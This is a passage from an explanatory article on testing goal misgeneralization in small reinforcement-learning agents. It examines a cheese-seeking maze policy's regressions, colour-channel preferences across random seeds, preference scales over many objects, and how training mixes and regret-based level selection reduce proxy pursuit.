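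Six features beat that baseline on their own. The straight-line distance from the cheese to the 5×5 block reached 77.5%, and the distance to the corner square 77.3%. The straight-line and path distances from the decision square to the cheese reached 76.1% and 75.4%, and the two path distances from the cheese to the top right reached 73.5% and 73.2%. All six had negative coefficients, so the mouse was less likely to get the cheese when any of these distances was longer. The other five features did slightly worse than the baseline.

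After further checks, the researchers kept three features, which together predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. The table shows how accuracy changes when some are left out.

| Features used for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without the straight-line distance from cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| Without the path distance from decision square to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without the straight-line distance from decision square to cheese | 81.7% |
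| Only the straight-line distance from cheese to corner | 77.3% |
| None (always predict "cheese") | 71.4% |

The three features reduce the share of wrong predictions from 28.6% to 17.6%. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable because the policy's actions are partly random. If the mouse takes the cheese in 80% of similar mazes, even an experimenter who knows that rate exactly will be wrong in 20% of them. The 82.4% accuracy therefore doesn't measure what share of the influences on the mouse the regression captures, or how strongly the mouse prefers the cheese.

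The distance from the cheese to the corner contributes the most. A path-only discounting agent shouldn't be sensitive to this distance, so the result counts against that account. In an example from Mini and colleagues' first forum post, the mouse made a four-square detour to pick up the cheese on its way to the top right of one maze, but in another maze it wouldn't make a two-square detour for cheese that was farther from the corner.

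The distance to the corner may not itself be the cause, because it tends to be greater in larger mazes and the regression has no feature for maze size.

### Two distances that rise and fall together

Leaving out the path distance to the cheese lowers accuracy by 0.5 percentage points, or about 26 of the 5,239 mazes. Leaving out the straight-line distance lowers it by 0.7 points, and leaving out both lowers it by 5.1. The two distances provide much of the same information, so it is hard to tell which one affects the mouse.

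Statisticians call this problem collinearity, and here it comes from the correlation of 0.886 between the two distances. The variance inflation factor (VIF) measures how much less precise a coefficient becomes as a result. To calculate it, the researcher predicts one feature from the others and finds *R*², the share of its variation that they account for. The VIF is

VIF = 1 ÷ (1 − *R*²).

Two features with a correlation of 0.886 have an *R*² of 0.785 and a VIF of 4.65. In the forum post where the team first published these statistics, the two distances have VIFs of 4.64 and 4.66 in the three-feature regression, so nearly all of their inflation comes from their correlation with each other. The third feature, the cheese's distance to the corner, has a VIF of 1.05. Mini and colleagues treat values above 4 as a warning.

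A VIF of 4.65 makes the standard errors about 2.2 times as large. The 5,239 mazes therefore estimate these two coefficients about as precisely as 1,130 mazes with uncorrelated features would, which is still a fair amount of data. The main difficulty, which more random mazes wouldn't remove, is that the regression may assume the wrong shape for an effect. For instance, if the effect of path distance levels off after ten steps or so, a regression that assumes a constant slope will fit poorly, and a closely related feature such as straight-line distance can improve the fit even if it doesn't influence the mouse.

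Collinearity is much worse when the regression includes all six of the individually useful features. The straight-line distances from the cheese to the top-right corner square and to the top-right 5×5 block then have VIFs of about 108, because the square and the block are nearly the same place. Their coefficients' standard errors are more than ten times as large as they would be without the collinearity.

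### Checking whether coefficients change sign

Mini and colleagues fitted the six-feature regression on 2,000 random splits of the data to find out which features they could trust. If a distance has a negative coefficient on its own but a positive one when other features are included, or if the sign depends on which mazes are in the sample, the coefficient is probably compensating for another feature. They kept the only three features whose coefficients never changed sign. The six-feature regression was 84.1% accurate, and dropping the other three features lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points.

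The published figures contain two discrepancies relevant to this check. Mini and colleagues based the paper on their forum posts, but the paper and the post on the statistics don't fully agree.

In the six-feature regression, the coefficient for the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is 0.523 in the paper and −0.523 in the forum post. Every other number in the two tables is identical. The negative figure is almost certainly correct, because the coefficient is −0.516 in the three-feature regression and this is one of the three features whose coefficients reportedly didn't change sign.

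The other discrepancy concerns a further check, in which the team ran regressions on 200 random subsets of the features. According to the paper, none of the three chosen features ever changed sign. According to the forum post, the two distances between the decision square and the cheese never did, but the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner had "a few sign flips". These flips are plausible because some subsets would include both that distance and its near-duplicate, the distance to the 5×5 block. They are no reason to doubt the feature, but the paper's description of the check is probably too strong.

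### The missing distance to the corner

Unlike the logistic choice model described above, the three-feature regression leaves out how far the mouse would have to walk to the corner. The team found signs that this distance matters but interpreted them differently.

In their first analysis, Mini and colleagues used four features to predict whether the mouse would get the cheese, and were right in 83.3% of held-out mazes, against a baseline of 69.1%. One feature, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the corner, had a coefficient of +1.326, meaning that the mouse was more likely to get the cheese when the corner was farther away. They had expected the opposite, because mazes in which everything is close to the corner look more like the training mazes. They wrote that they didn't understand the result and later called it a statistical artefact.

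However, the choice model predicts a positive sign. A more distant corner is a less attractive alternative, so the mouse should take the cheese more often.

The same reasoning may explain one of the sign changes in the six-feature regression. Since the mazes have no loops, the route from the cheese to the corner passes through the decision square, and its length is *a* + *b*. The extra steps to the cheese are *a* − *b*, or 2*a* − (*a* + *b*). If extra steps make the mouse less likely to take the cheese, then in a regression that includes both *a* and *a* + *b*, the coefficient on *a* should be negative and the coefficient on *a* + *b* positive. In the six-feature regression, they are −1.200 and +1.142. When used alone, *a* + *b* can still have a negative coefficient because it contains *a*.

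Mini and colleagues took such changes of sign as evidence that a feature had no meaningful influence, but the algebra shows that a real influence can also produce a change of sign. According to the forum post, adding the path distance from cheese to corner to the three chosen features raised the accuracy from 82.4% to 84.1%, as high as with all six. The gain might come from maze size or some other feature that varies with path length, and the distance from the decision square to the corner predicted nothing by itself. Still, the regression gives no good reason to assume that the mouse ignores how far away the corner is.

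### Editing walls and running a second batch

Changing the path distance in an experiment gives better evidence of its effect than a regression coefficient does. Mini and colleagues published one maze before and after they edited its walls. The edit lengthened the route from the decision square to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances, and the mouse became far less likely to head for the cheese. In the forum post, the team reports that other hand edits reliably had the same effect on the mouse's first step, though they describe this work as extensive but not rigorous. Together, the regression and the edits are good evidence that path distance influences the choice.

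The case for straight-line distance is weaker. The team found it harder to edit a maze so that only this distance changed, and the few edits they made gave mixed results. They also ran the regression on a second batch of 10,000 mazes, where leaving out the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese did not reduce accuracy, according to the forum post. The paper says only that the conclusions held on the second batch.

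This matters because much of the argument against a discounting agent depends on straight-line distance to the cheese. The paper's main text concludes that visual closeness to the cheese activates the network's pursuit of it, but in the appendix the researchers say only that they suspect an effect. The more cautious claim fits the evidence better. The effect of the cheese's distance to the corner doesn't depend on straight-line distance to the cheese, and it held in both batches.

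### Thirteen networks

The team also fitted the three-feature regression to the networks with *n* from 3 to 15, using about 550 mazes per network. They left out the networks with *n* = 1 and *n* = 2, which didn't pursue cheese outside the top-right 5×5 block.

| *n* | Straight-line distance, cheese to corner | Path distance, decision square to cheese | Straight-line distance, decision square to cheese |
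|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.935 | −0.681 | 0.000 |
| 4 | −1.438 | −0.276 | −0.476 |
| 5 | −1.278 | −0.348 | −0.745 |
| 6 | −1.361 | −1.606 | −0.324 |
| 7 | −1.670 | −1.087 | −0.208 |
| 8 | −1.833 | −0.759 | −0.606 |
| 9 | −1.943 | −0.933 | −0.112 |
| 10 | −2.075 | −1.051 | −0.040 |
| 11 | −1.212 | −1.102 | 0.000 |
| 12 | −1.732 | −0.860 | 0.000 |
| 13 | −2.286 | −1.002 | −0.045 |
| 14 | −1.394 | −0.743 | +0.150 |
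| 15 | −1.726 | −0.663 | −0.402 |

The path distance to the cheese and the cheese's distance from the corner have negative coefficients in all thirteen networks. The coefficient for the straight-line distance to the cheese is negative in nine, positive in one and exactly zero in three, where the penalty removed the feature because it added too little to the fit. This analysis uses a tenth as many mazes as the main one, so its standard errors are roughly three times as large, and a weak but real effect could easily disappear in some networks. Even so, straight-line distance again has the least support.

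The *n* = 5 row also shows the effect of collinearity. The coefficients for path and straight-line distance to the cheese were −0.577 and −0.516 in the main analysis, but they are −0.348 and −0.745 in the smaller sample, so straight-line distance now has the larger effect. Their sum is −1.093 in both cases. The exact match is a coincidence, but it is typical for the sum to be more stable than its parts, because the mazes determine the combined effect of two correlated distances much better than they determine how to divide it.

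The cheese's distance from the corner mattered even for the network with *n* = 15, which had found cheese in a much larger region during training. In the table, the coefficient shows no sign of shrinking as *n* grows. However, each of the thirteen rows comes from a single training run, so differences between them may be due to chance in training as well as to *n*.

### Why these coefficients don't give an indifference distance

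The paper doesn't explain how the researchers scaled the features, which can't have been in plain squares and steps. So −0.577 can't be read as the change in log-odds per extra step or used to calculate an indifference distance.

Consider a maze with the cheese 8 steps from the decision square, 5.7 squares from it in a straight line, and 8 squares from the corner. The three-feature regression has an intercept of 1.355 and a coefficient of −1.405 for the distance to the corner. With unscaled features, the log-odds would be

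1.355 − 0.577 × 8 − 0.516 × 5.7 − 1.405 × 8 = −17.4,

and the mouse would reach the cheese about once in 37 million runs. It actually reached the cheese in most mazes. The intercept by itself corresponds to a rate of 79%, which would make sense if the researchers had shifted each feature so that its average was zero, and divided it by its standard deviation. The coefficient of −0.577 would then apply to one standard deviation of path distance. Converting it to steps would require that standard deviation, which the paper doesn't give.

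Mini and colleagues warn against relying on the size of the coefficients and base their conclusions on the signs and their stability. Researchers running a new study can avoid the problem by leaving distances in steps or reporting how they scaled them.

### How far away the cheese still has an effect

Even when the units are known, the effect of distance may not be linear. *Exploring shard-like behavior*, a 2024 study of the same network, compared the network's action probabilities on every square with and without the cheese, in a maze with all its inner walls removed. The study placed the cheese in different corners and near the centre. Each time, the cheese changed the mouse's behaviour strongly on nearby squares and hardly at all on distant ones.

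They then fixed the cheese in the bottom-left corner and moved the mouse away from it along the diagonal. At each position they measured how much the cheese changed the network's internal activations. In the later layers, this effect became much smaller once the mouse was about 4 squares away diagonally, which is 8 steps or 5.7 squares in a straight line.

The network's activations encoded the presence of cheese even when the cheese was far away and had little effect on the mouse's actions. A simple classifier trained on those activations could tell whether there was cheese in the maze wherever the mouse stood, with almost perfect accuracy in most layers and about 90% at the output.

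If the attraction fades within a few squares, the curve is steep near the cheese and flat beyond. A single slope would then underestimate the effect of the first few steps and overestimate the effect of later ones, and an indifference distance calculated from it could be very inaccurate. The experimenter can check for this by grouping levels by distance and comparing the log-odds in each group with the fitted line. The range of about 4 squares may not apply in corridors, because an open room without walls is unlike any training maze.

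### Layouts that separate the distances

To settle which distance matters, the experimenter needs designed mazes that vary each one independently of the others.

In an 11×11 maze with coordinates counted from the bottom left, the stem runs from (0, 0) four squares up and four right, to a fork at (4, 4). The corner branch goes six squares up and six right, to (10, 10). The cheese branch has four versions.

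| Route from the fork to the cheese | Cheese at | Path distance | Straight-line distance | Cheese to corner, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 right, 2 down, 4 left | (4, 2) | 10 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| 6 right, 2 down, 6 left | (4, 2) | 14 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| 6 right, 4 down | (10, 0) | 10 | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| 6 right, 2 down, 2 left, 2 down, 2 right | (10, 0) | 14 | 7.2 | 10.0 |

The cheese is always 10 squares from the corner, the corner is always 12 steps from the fork, and the cheese branch always begins with a step to the right. Each path length occurs with each straight-line distance, so path length and straight-line distance are uncorrelated.

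A discounting agent with fixed values should behave the same in the first and third versions, and the same in the second and fourth. Suppose the log-odds of stepping towards the cheese are instead 1.0, 0.4, 0.5 and −0.1, in the order of the table. Four extra steps lower the log-odds by 0.6 at either straight-line distance, or 0.15 per step. Moving the cheese from 2.0 to 7.2 squares away lowers them by 0.5 at either path length, or about 0.1 per square. This mouse responds to both path length and straight-line distance, and because the slopes are per step and per square, the experimenter can calculate an indifference distance for each cheese position.

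One set of four mazes isn't enough, because the mouse might respond to the fact that (10, 0) is in a corner of the picture and (4, 2) isn't. The experimenter should repeat the set with other forks, with reflected copies, and inside larger mazes whose remaining walls vary at random. The experimenter should also subtract the log-odds measured in the same maze without cheese. Comparing the four versions within each set keeps differences between mazes out of the result.

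Two more changes would cover the remaining features. Moving the cheese nearer to the corner, while keeping both distances from the fork the same, would test the strongest feature in the regression separately from maze size. Adding a bend to lengthen the corner branch from 12 steps to 16 would show whether a more distant corner makes the mouse more likely to take the cheese.

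## Repeating the test with other object pairs, random seeds and training mixes

A choice rate or a regression describes one trained agent, but the experimenter usually wants to know what a training procedure produces. One agent is only a single sample of that. Training again with a different random seed may produce an agent with different preferences. Testing the same agent on a different pair of objects may show that the experimenter misread its first choice.

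### What a 50% average can hide

Suppose 100 agents, trained in the same way except for the random seed, take a yellow gem over a red line in 50% of episodes on average. This average could mean that every agent takes each object about half the time, or that half the agents aim for the gem whenever they can and the other half aim for the line. In the simplified maze, accidental contact limits a full preference to about 80%, so the split population would have 50 agents that take the gem in about 80% of episodes and 50 that take it in about 20%.

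The two populations differ in how much the rates vary between agents. If every agent is indifferent and is tested in 1,000 levels, chance alone gives the rates a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. In the split population, the standard deviation is 30 points. Even 10 levels per agent would be enough to see the difference, with standard deviations of about 16 and 33 points.

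The experimenter should therefore plot one dot per agent, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek do with choice rate and episode length.

A capable agent that takes the gem 50% of the time might take either object in any given level, or it might always take the gem in half the levels and the line in the rest. Ramanauskas and Şimşek ran every agent in the same 1,000 levels, so a second plot can show the share of agents that took the gem in each level, with one dot per level. If that share is near 0% or 100% in most levels, the layout determines the choice.

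For estimating the average over training runs, more agents are worth more than more levels. In the split population, 10 agents with 1,000 levels each give a standard error of 9.5 points, whereas 100 agents with 100 levels each give 3.0 points for the same number of episodes. A handful of agents can also agree by luck. If 30% of training runs produced agents that prefer the line, five runs in a row would still all produce gem-preferring agents 17% of the time. (The 2022 paper with the original gem test reports that its results held across "multiple random seeds", without saying in that passage how many.)

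The obstacle is training time. Training 100 agents on one graphics processor takes about 67 hours at 40 minutes each, but would take more than five months at 40 hours each, as in the original maze.

### Replacing the red line with a green one

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents and ran them for more than 10 million episodes. The first 100 each trained for 10 million steps and learned to reach a yellow line in mazes with textured backgrounds. These agents differed only in the seed, which changed both the network's initial weights and the levels it trained on.

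When these agents chose between a red line and a yellow gem, most of them strongly preferred the gem, while several had no preference but still navigated well. The majority's choice matches the original 89% result, which looked like a preference for colour over shape.

The researchers then changed the line to green. Many agents now took the line, even though an agent that chooses by colour should take the yellow gem over a green line as readily as over a red one. Others still took the gem. With a blue line, some agents lost much of their skill.

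The image's separate red, green and blue channels explain this result. Yellow is full red and full green with no blue, so an agent can find a yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both, and get the same reward. An agent that relies on the green channel has trouble detecting a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem. When offered a green line instead, it can detect the line as well as the gem, and may choose the line, which has the familiar shape. An agent that relies on the red channel can detect the red line but not the green one.

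This doesn't explain why so many more agents took the line when it was green than when it was red. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected the background pictures. The colours in these pictures are not evenly spread over the three channels, so an object may stand out more in one channel than in another. When they trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, the results for the red and green lines became much more alike. With grey backgrounds the difference disappeared, although more agents lost their skill. So the strong "preference for colour" in the first test depended partly on the backgrounds in the training levels.

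The agents trained on black backgrounds also chose between a red line and a green line. About as many preferred red as green, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels. Nothing in the training task favoured either colour.

### A model with three weights

A simple model helps explain what each pair of objects can reveal. Suppose an agent scores an object by adding *r* if it shows in the red channel, *g* if it shows in the green channel, and *ℓ* if it is a line. The yellow gem then scores *r* + *g*, the red line *ℓ* + *r*, and the green line *ℓ* + *g*. The agent tends to take the object with the higher score.

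The agent prefers the gem to the red line if *r* + *g* > *ℓ* + *r*. Both objects show in the red channel, so the red weight cancels and the condition becomes *g* > *ℓ*. The original gem test therefore compared shape with the green channel, not with colour in general.

| Weights, largest first | Red line or yellow gem | Green line or yellow gem | Red line or green line |
|---|---|---|---|
| *g*, *ℓ*, *r* | Gem | Green line | Green line |
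| *g*, *r*, *ℓ* | Gem | Gem | Green line |
| *r*, *g*, *ℓ* | Gem | Gem | Red line |
| *r*, *ℓ*, *g* | Red line | Gem | Red line |
| *ℓ*, *g*, *r* | Red line | Green line | Green line |
| *ℓ*, *r*, *g* | Red line | Green line | Red line |

Three of the six kinds of agent take the gem over the red line. An agent that puts colour before shape should also take it over the green line, but only two of the three would.

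Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested the channel explanation with a regression on the 100 agents from the black mazes. If the explanation is right, the agents that most preferred the green line to the red line should also be the ones that most preferred the yellow gem to the red line. They found an *R*² of 0.56, so one preference accounts for 56% of the variance between agents in the other, a weaker relationship than they had expected.

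Sampling error can't explain the other 44%. Each rate comes from 1,000 levels, so its standard error is at most 1.6 points. If the agents' true rates had a standard deviation of 15 points, sampling would contribute only about 1% of the variance.

But the three-weight model would also give an *R*² below 1. In that model, the preference for the green line over the red depends on *g* − *r*, while the preference for the gem over the red line depends on *g* − *ℓ*. The two differ whenever agents vary in the weight they give to shape. If an agent that relies more on green relies correspondingly less on red, the model predicts an *R*² of 0.56 when *ℓ* varies about nine-tenths as much between agents as *g* does. This figure is rough because the weights predict log-odds and the regression used choice rates. On this reading, the agents did learn something about shape, and some learned more than others.

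The red line appears in both tests, which weakens the regression. Anything else that makes an agent avoid red lines, such as mistaking them for walls, would also make the two results correlate. A cleaner check would replace one of the tests with the test of the green line against the yellow gem, which the same agents also took.

### What the channels don't explain

Another 100 agents learned to reach a red line on a black background. A red line shows in only one color channel, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected no misgeneralization. They then gave the agents a choice between a yellow line and a red gem. Roughly half pursued the line and half the gem, and the researchers say they can't explain why.

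An agent that looked only at the red channel would see the line and the gem as equally bright. It would take the line if it had learned the shape, and otherwise have no preference. Neither case explains why half the agents in a population would pursue the gem.

In the three-weight model, the yellow line scores *ℓ* + *r* + *g* and the red gem scores *r*, so an agent takes the gem only if *ℓ* + *g* is negative. This would happen if some agents had learned to avoid things that show in the green channel. There is some evidence for this, since these agents chose a red line over a green or blue one at rates above the 80% ceiling. An experimenter could test the idea by having the gem-takers choose between a red line and a yellow line, which differ only in the green channel. If the gem-takers prefer the red line and the line-takers don't, avoidance of green is a good candidate explanation.

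Agent-1983, from this group, is harder to explain (the researchers name each agent after its seed). It had never earned a reward from anything blue, yet it slightly preferred a blue line to a red gem and competently pursued a blue line when the alternative was green.

### Placing several objects on one scale

With more than two objects, the experimenter can test whether an agent's choices form a consistent ranking. Choices are transitive if an agent that usually takes A over B, and B over C, also usually takes A over C. If the choices aren't transitive, no ranking describes them all, and the agent's choice from one pair is a poor guide to its choice from another.

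Agent-8894, trained on a yellow line in black mazes, preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. (The paper places the agent's dot at opposite corners of the same plot in two passages, but both give this ordering.) An agent that relied on one channel could not produce this ranking. If it used only green, it would take the gem over the red line, and if it used only red, it would not take the green line over the red. In the three-weight model, the ordering requires *ℓ* > *g* > *r*, which agrees with Ramanauskas and Şimşek's guess that the agent had learned the line shape and, less strongly, a liking for green. If its preferences are transitive, it would also take the green line over the yellow gem.

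The Bradley–Terry model is a stricter test, because it predicts how often the agent takes A over C and not just which of them it usually takes. It gives every object a score *s* and sets the probability of taking A over B at

*P*(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*s*_A − *s*_B)).

The log-odds of the choice are then the difference between the scores, so log-odds add up along a chain of objects. If an agent takes A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, the log-odds are 0.85 and 1.39. Their sum is 2.23, so the agent should take A over C 90% of the time. If it did so only 60% of the time, its choices would still be transitive, but they wouldn't fit the scale.

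Accidental contact can make a good scale appear to fit poorly. Suppose that in the simplified maze an agent takes A over B in 75% of levels and B over C in 75%. The model then predicts that it will take A over C in 90%, but accidents cap the observed rate at 80%. Correcting for a 20% accident rate raises both 75% figures to 92%. The model then predicts that the agent aims for A over C 99% of the time and touches A first in just under 80% of levels. The experimenter should therefore correct the rates before fitting the scores.

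An apparent violation of transitivity can also be noise. Agent-6406 slightly preferred a cyan line to a yellow one, yellow to purple, and purple to cyan. Ramanauskas and Şimşek call this "almost surely just a statistical artefact" because the preferences were between 45% and 50%. An agent with no preference among three objects would show a cycle one time in four, because each of the three comparisons is a coin toss and two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. It would repeat the same cycle in a fresh set of levels only one time in eight, so a second test is a simple way to check whether the cycle is noise.

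### A scale for 24 objects

Brown and Young fitted such a scale to each of their 298 agents, using the results for all 276 pairs of their 24 objects, about 8.2 million episodes in total. They used Elo scores, the chess version of the Bradley–Terry model, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1.

Brown and Young also treated "neither" as a competitor. Suppose an agent reaches object A in 50 of 100 episodes, object B in 20, and neither in 30. This gives three comparisons: A beats B in 50 of 70, A beats "neither" in 50 of 80, and B beats "neither" in 20 of 50. If "neither" has a score of zero, A scores about +89 and B about −70. The agent prefers A to B, and it lets time run out more often than it goes to B. A choice rate that left out the 30 unfinished episodes would show only the preference for A over B. Most of their agents had negative average scores, so they usually ignored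 most objects.

The researchers tested whether the scores could predict choices in pairs not used to fit them, by fitting the scores on three-quarters of each agent's pairs and predicting the rest. The scores predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the held-out pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Predicted and observed rates differed by about 9 percentage points on average, partly because of sampling noise from having only 100 episodes per pair. The 89.7% excludes pairs whose rates were less than 10 points apart, so it is weak evidence of how well the scores rank objects that an agent values almost equally.

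The agents had trained with one goal object at a time, or with one goal object and one distractor that gave no reward. They mostly ranked unfamiliar objects consistently, although their training didn't require it.

The scores also show that whether an agent values colour or shape more can vary even within one kind of maze. An agent trained on a red cross valued crosses far more than red objects, whereas an agent trained on a red diamond valued red objects strongly and diamonds only weakly. Red, green and blue each use a single channel, so these colours avoid one problem with the yellow line. But Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so the difference between these two agents could be partly luck. The finding that crosses are the most influential feature is more reliable because it averages over many agents.

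### Outliers among 512 agents

A few of the first agents behaved oddly, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek looked for more like them. They trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background, again changing only the random seed. White appears in all three color channels, which gives an agent more ways to learn the task. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels per pair, and recorded which object it preferred and how long its episodes lasted.

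Agent-439 was the only one of the 512 that navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Because these objects differ in shape and in the blue channel, it must have given more weight to blue than to the line shape. Agent-56 and Agent-3824 seemed to ignore blue, since they showed no preference for the white line they had trained on over a yellow one.

Other agents stood out for their loss of skill. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines were red, green or blue. Agent-1278 and Agent-410 both had a very high preference for blue lines, but only Agent-1278 lost its skill when choosing between red and green. Agent-9510 lost much of its skill when the maze contained two white lines identical to its training object, evidently because there were two targets. A pair of identical training objects is therefore a useful control in any two-target test.

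Searching 512 × 22 numbers for anything unusual is bound to turn up something by chance. With 1,000 levels per test, an indifferent agent will land 5 or more percentage points away from 50% about once in 600 tests, and these agents took 5,632. A preference as strong as Agent-439's is far too large to be sampling noise, but the experimenter should confirm smaller oddities on new levels.

The frequency of such agents is also uncertain. One case in 512 gives a 95% interval from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. If the true frequency is 1 in 500, an experimenter who trains 100 agents has an 18% chance of seeing at least one, and would need about 1,500 agents for a 95% chance. Ramanauskas and Şimşek point out that nobody could repeat the training of a frontier AI model on this scale, so a finding about such a model might not hold if it were trained again.

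### Training on one goal and then another

The experimenter can also hold the test pairs fixed and change the agent's training. Brown and Young trained many of their agents on two goals, one after the other. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds after the second stage. Testing it only with objects from the second stage would not have shown this.

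The result was different when the two goals shared a feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more than before, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did.

Brown and Young explain both results with a model they call latent policy gradients. In the model's simplest form, an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and training on a goal raises the values of its two features equally until their sum reaches a target. If all values start at 0 and the target is 1, training on a red diamond gives red 0.5 and diamond 0.5. A red cross already has a value of 0.5, so the second stage has to add only 0.25 to red and 0.25 to cross.

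| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Because red already predicts the reward, cross gains less value. The shape trained first ends up with the higher value. If the goals share no feature, as with the blue diamond and the red cross, every feature ends with a value of 0.5, whichever goal is trained first. In the experiments, too, training order had a strong effect only when the two goals shared a feature.

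The full model also lets some features gain value faster than others and lets training on one feature change the value of another. It has 57 parameters, shared by all 298 agents, and predicts an agent's choices only from that agent's training history. It predicted the preferred object in 79% of clear-cut pairs, or 88% on a measure that keeps the "neither" episodes. A version that used only the latest goal scored 72% and 77%. A version given both goals but not their order did almost as well as the full model, so for most pairs, what an agent has trained on matters more than the order.

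### Widening the region that holds the cheese

Training mixes can also vary in how often they separate the intended goal from the proxy. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese in a top-right region that ranged in size from 1 to 16, then tested them with cheese anywhere in the maze. Agents trained with larger regions found the cheese more often. But agents still used the location as a proxy unless the region was quite large, which somewhat surprised the researchers.

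Discounting may be part of the reason. When the region is small, a mouse can go to the corner first and look for the cheese from there. If this adds 10 steps, a discount factor of 0.999 reduces the reward by only about 1%, so training does little to discourage the habit. At test, when the cheese is on the far side of the maze, the same habit takes the mouse to the wrong place.

A larger region puts the cheese away from the corner more often and also lets it be farther away. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied these separately. In their main experiments, a chosen share of the training levels had the cheese anywhere in the maze, and the rest had it in the corner. In another experiment, they restricted the cheese in the first group of levels to a block around the corner and varied the size of the block. Agents trained by the standard method of drawing levels at random collected little cheese at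 every block size.

### How many levels must separate the goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of training levels that separated the goal from the proxy from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They tested each agent on 256 levels in which the goal and the proxy were mostly apart, and measured both a true return, which counted cheese, and a proxy return. The proxy return, which was never used in training, gave the agent a point the first time it reached the corner.

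With few separating levels in training, the standard method produced agents with a low true return and a high proxy return. Adding more of these levels raised the true return and lowered the proxy return. The corner maze and the keys and chests needed about 10% separating levels, but the cheese on a dish needed only about 1%. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place. So an experimenter can't assume that a threshold found in one environment will hold in a new one.

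The two returns only approximate a choice rate. In the corner maze, a mouse can score on both by visiting the corner and then collecting the cheese. In the dish maze, touching either object ends the episode, so the agent can score on only one when the objects are apart.

Including a few training levels that separate the two goals may not be enough to rule out the proxy. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share *α* of the training levels separate the goals. A mouse that always takes the best route to the corner gets the best possible return in the other levels and loses at most 1 in each separating level. Its average return is therefore at most *α* below the best possible. If training stops once the agent is within *ε* of the best return, and *α* is no larger than *ε*, the corner-seeking mouse meets that criterion. With 1% separating levels, for example, ignoring the cheese lowers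 the average return by at most 0.01. The proxy can therefore survive training, but whether it does depends on what the network learns most easily.

Longer training should help by making *ε* smaller, and it helped somewhat. In the dish maze with 0.1% separating levels, agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing when training continued beyond 200 million steps. With fewer separating levels, even 1.5 billion steps were not enough.

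### Choosing training levels by regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared the standard method with minimax-regret training. An agent's regret in a level is the best possible return minus the return it gets. A mouse that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when the cheese is elsewhere. In minimax-regret training, an automated adversary picks levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on them to reduce it.

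The simpler adversary keeps a store of 4,096 levels, discards those with low regret and replays the others. A more advanced one, ACCEL, also makes slightly altered copies of the stored levels. In the corner maze, every version of the method avoided misgeneralization with 1% separating levels, while the standard method needed about 10%. When ACCEL could calculate the best possible return exactly, it avoided misgeneralization in all three environments at every share above zero, down to 0.001%. When the share was zero, ACCEL had no separating levels to copy, but a variant whose edits could move the cheese created some.

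Designers usually can't calculate the best possible return, so the adversary estimates it from the highest return any agent has achieved in that level during training. This failed with the keys and chests. In levels with many keys and few chests, the agents seldom achieved a high return by chance, so the adversary underestimated the best possible return and calculated low regret for the levels that mattered most. As a result, ACCEL did worse than drawing levels at random.

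## Judging what the choices show about the agent's goals

The experimenter may want to conclude from the choice rates that the mouse "wants" the cheese. That could mean several things, some much harder to establish than others. The table lists four, starting with the one that needs the least evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The mouse took the cheese more often than the corner. | A choice rate that differs from an indifferent agent's rate in the same levels |
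| The cheese caused the mouse to go there. | Runs in the same mazes with the cheese moved or removed |
| The mouse ranks the cheese above the corner. | The same order of preference when the layout, the maze size and the other objects on offer change |
| The mouse represents the cheese as a goal. | A signal inside the network that affects what the mouse pursues, but not what it perceives or how well it navigates |

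A choice rate alone doesn't show that the cheese affected the mouse's choices, because a mouse that habitually moves in one direction would make the same trips without the cheese.

Even if the cheese does cause the trips, the mouse may not rank it above the corner. It might go to cheese within a few squares and otherwise head for the corner. A preference that changes with path distance doesn't rule out a ranking, because a discounting agent with fixed values would also give up distant cheese for a nearby corner. A preference that reverses while both path distances stay the same is stronger evidence against a ranking.

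The best evidence for a ranking comes from Brown and Young, whose single score per object predicted the agent's preference in 89.7% of held-out clear-cut pairs. But each score is an average over random mazes, so the scores would not show whether an agent preferred crosses when they were close and red objects when they were far away. Such a ranking also describes one trained agent, not the training procedure, since Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that agents with different random seeds can have different preferences.

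A ranking doesn't show what the network represents, either. Brown and Young's model of how training shapes preferences gives each agent ten underlying values, and works as well with eight. The model is a compact description fitted to the agents' choices. Their networks have 4.8 million parameters and need not contain anything that corresponds to the ten values.

### Several goals or one utility function

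Mini and colleagues conclude that the *n* = 5 network has several goals and that the maze determines which one it pursues. In their forum posts, the team calls these goals "shards". A shard affects behaviour more strongly in situations like those in which training rewarded it. Alternatively, the network could be described as having a single utility function, which assigns a fixed value to each outcome. It would then take whichever route has the highest total value after discounting.

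One of the team's arguments is that the network must have learned more than "go to the corner" to do so well in training. The cheese could be anywhere in the top-right 5×5 block, so a mouse that only went to the corner square would often have missed it. The network learned to get the cheese nearly every time. The team thinks it learned both to head for the top right and to approach nearby cheese. These two influences worked together in training, but at test they can favor different moves.

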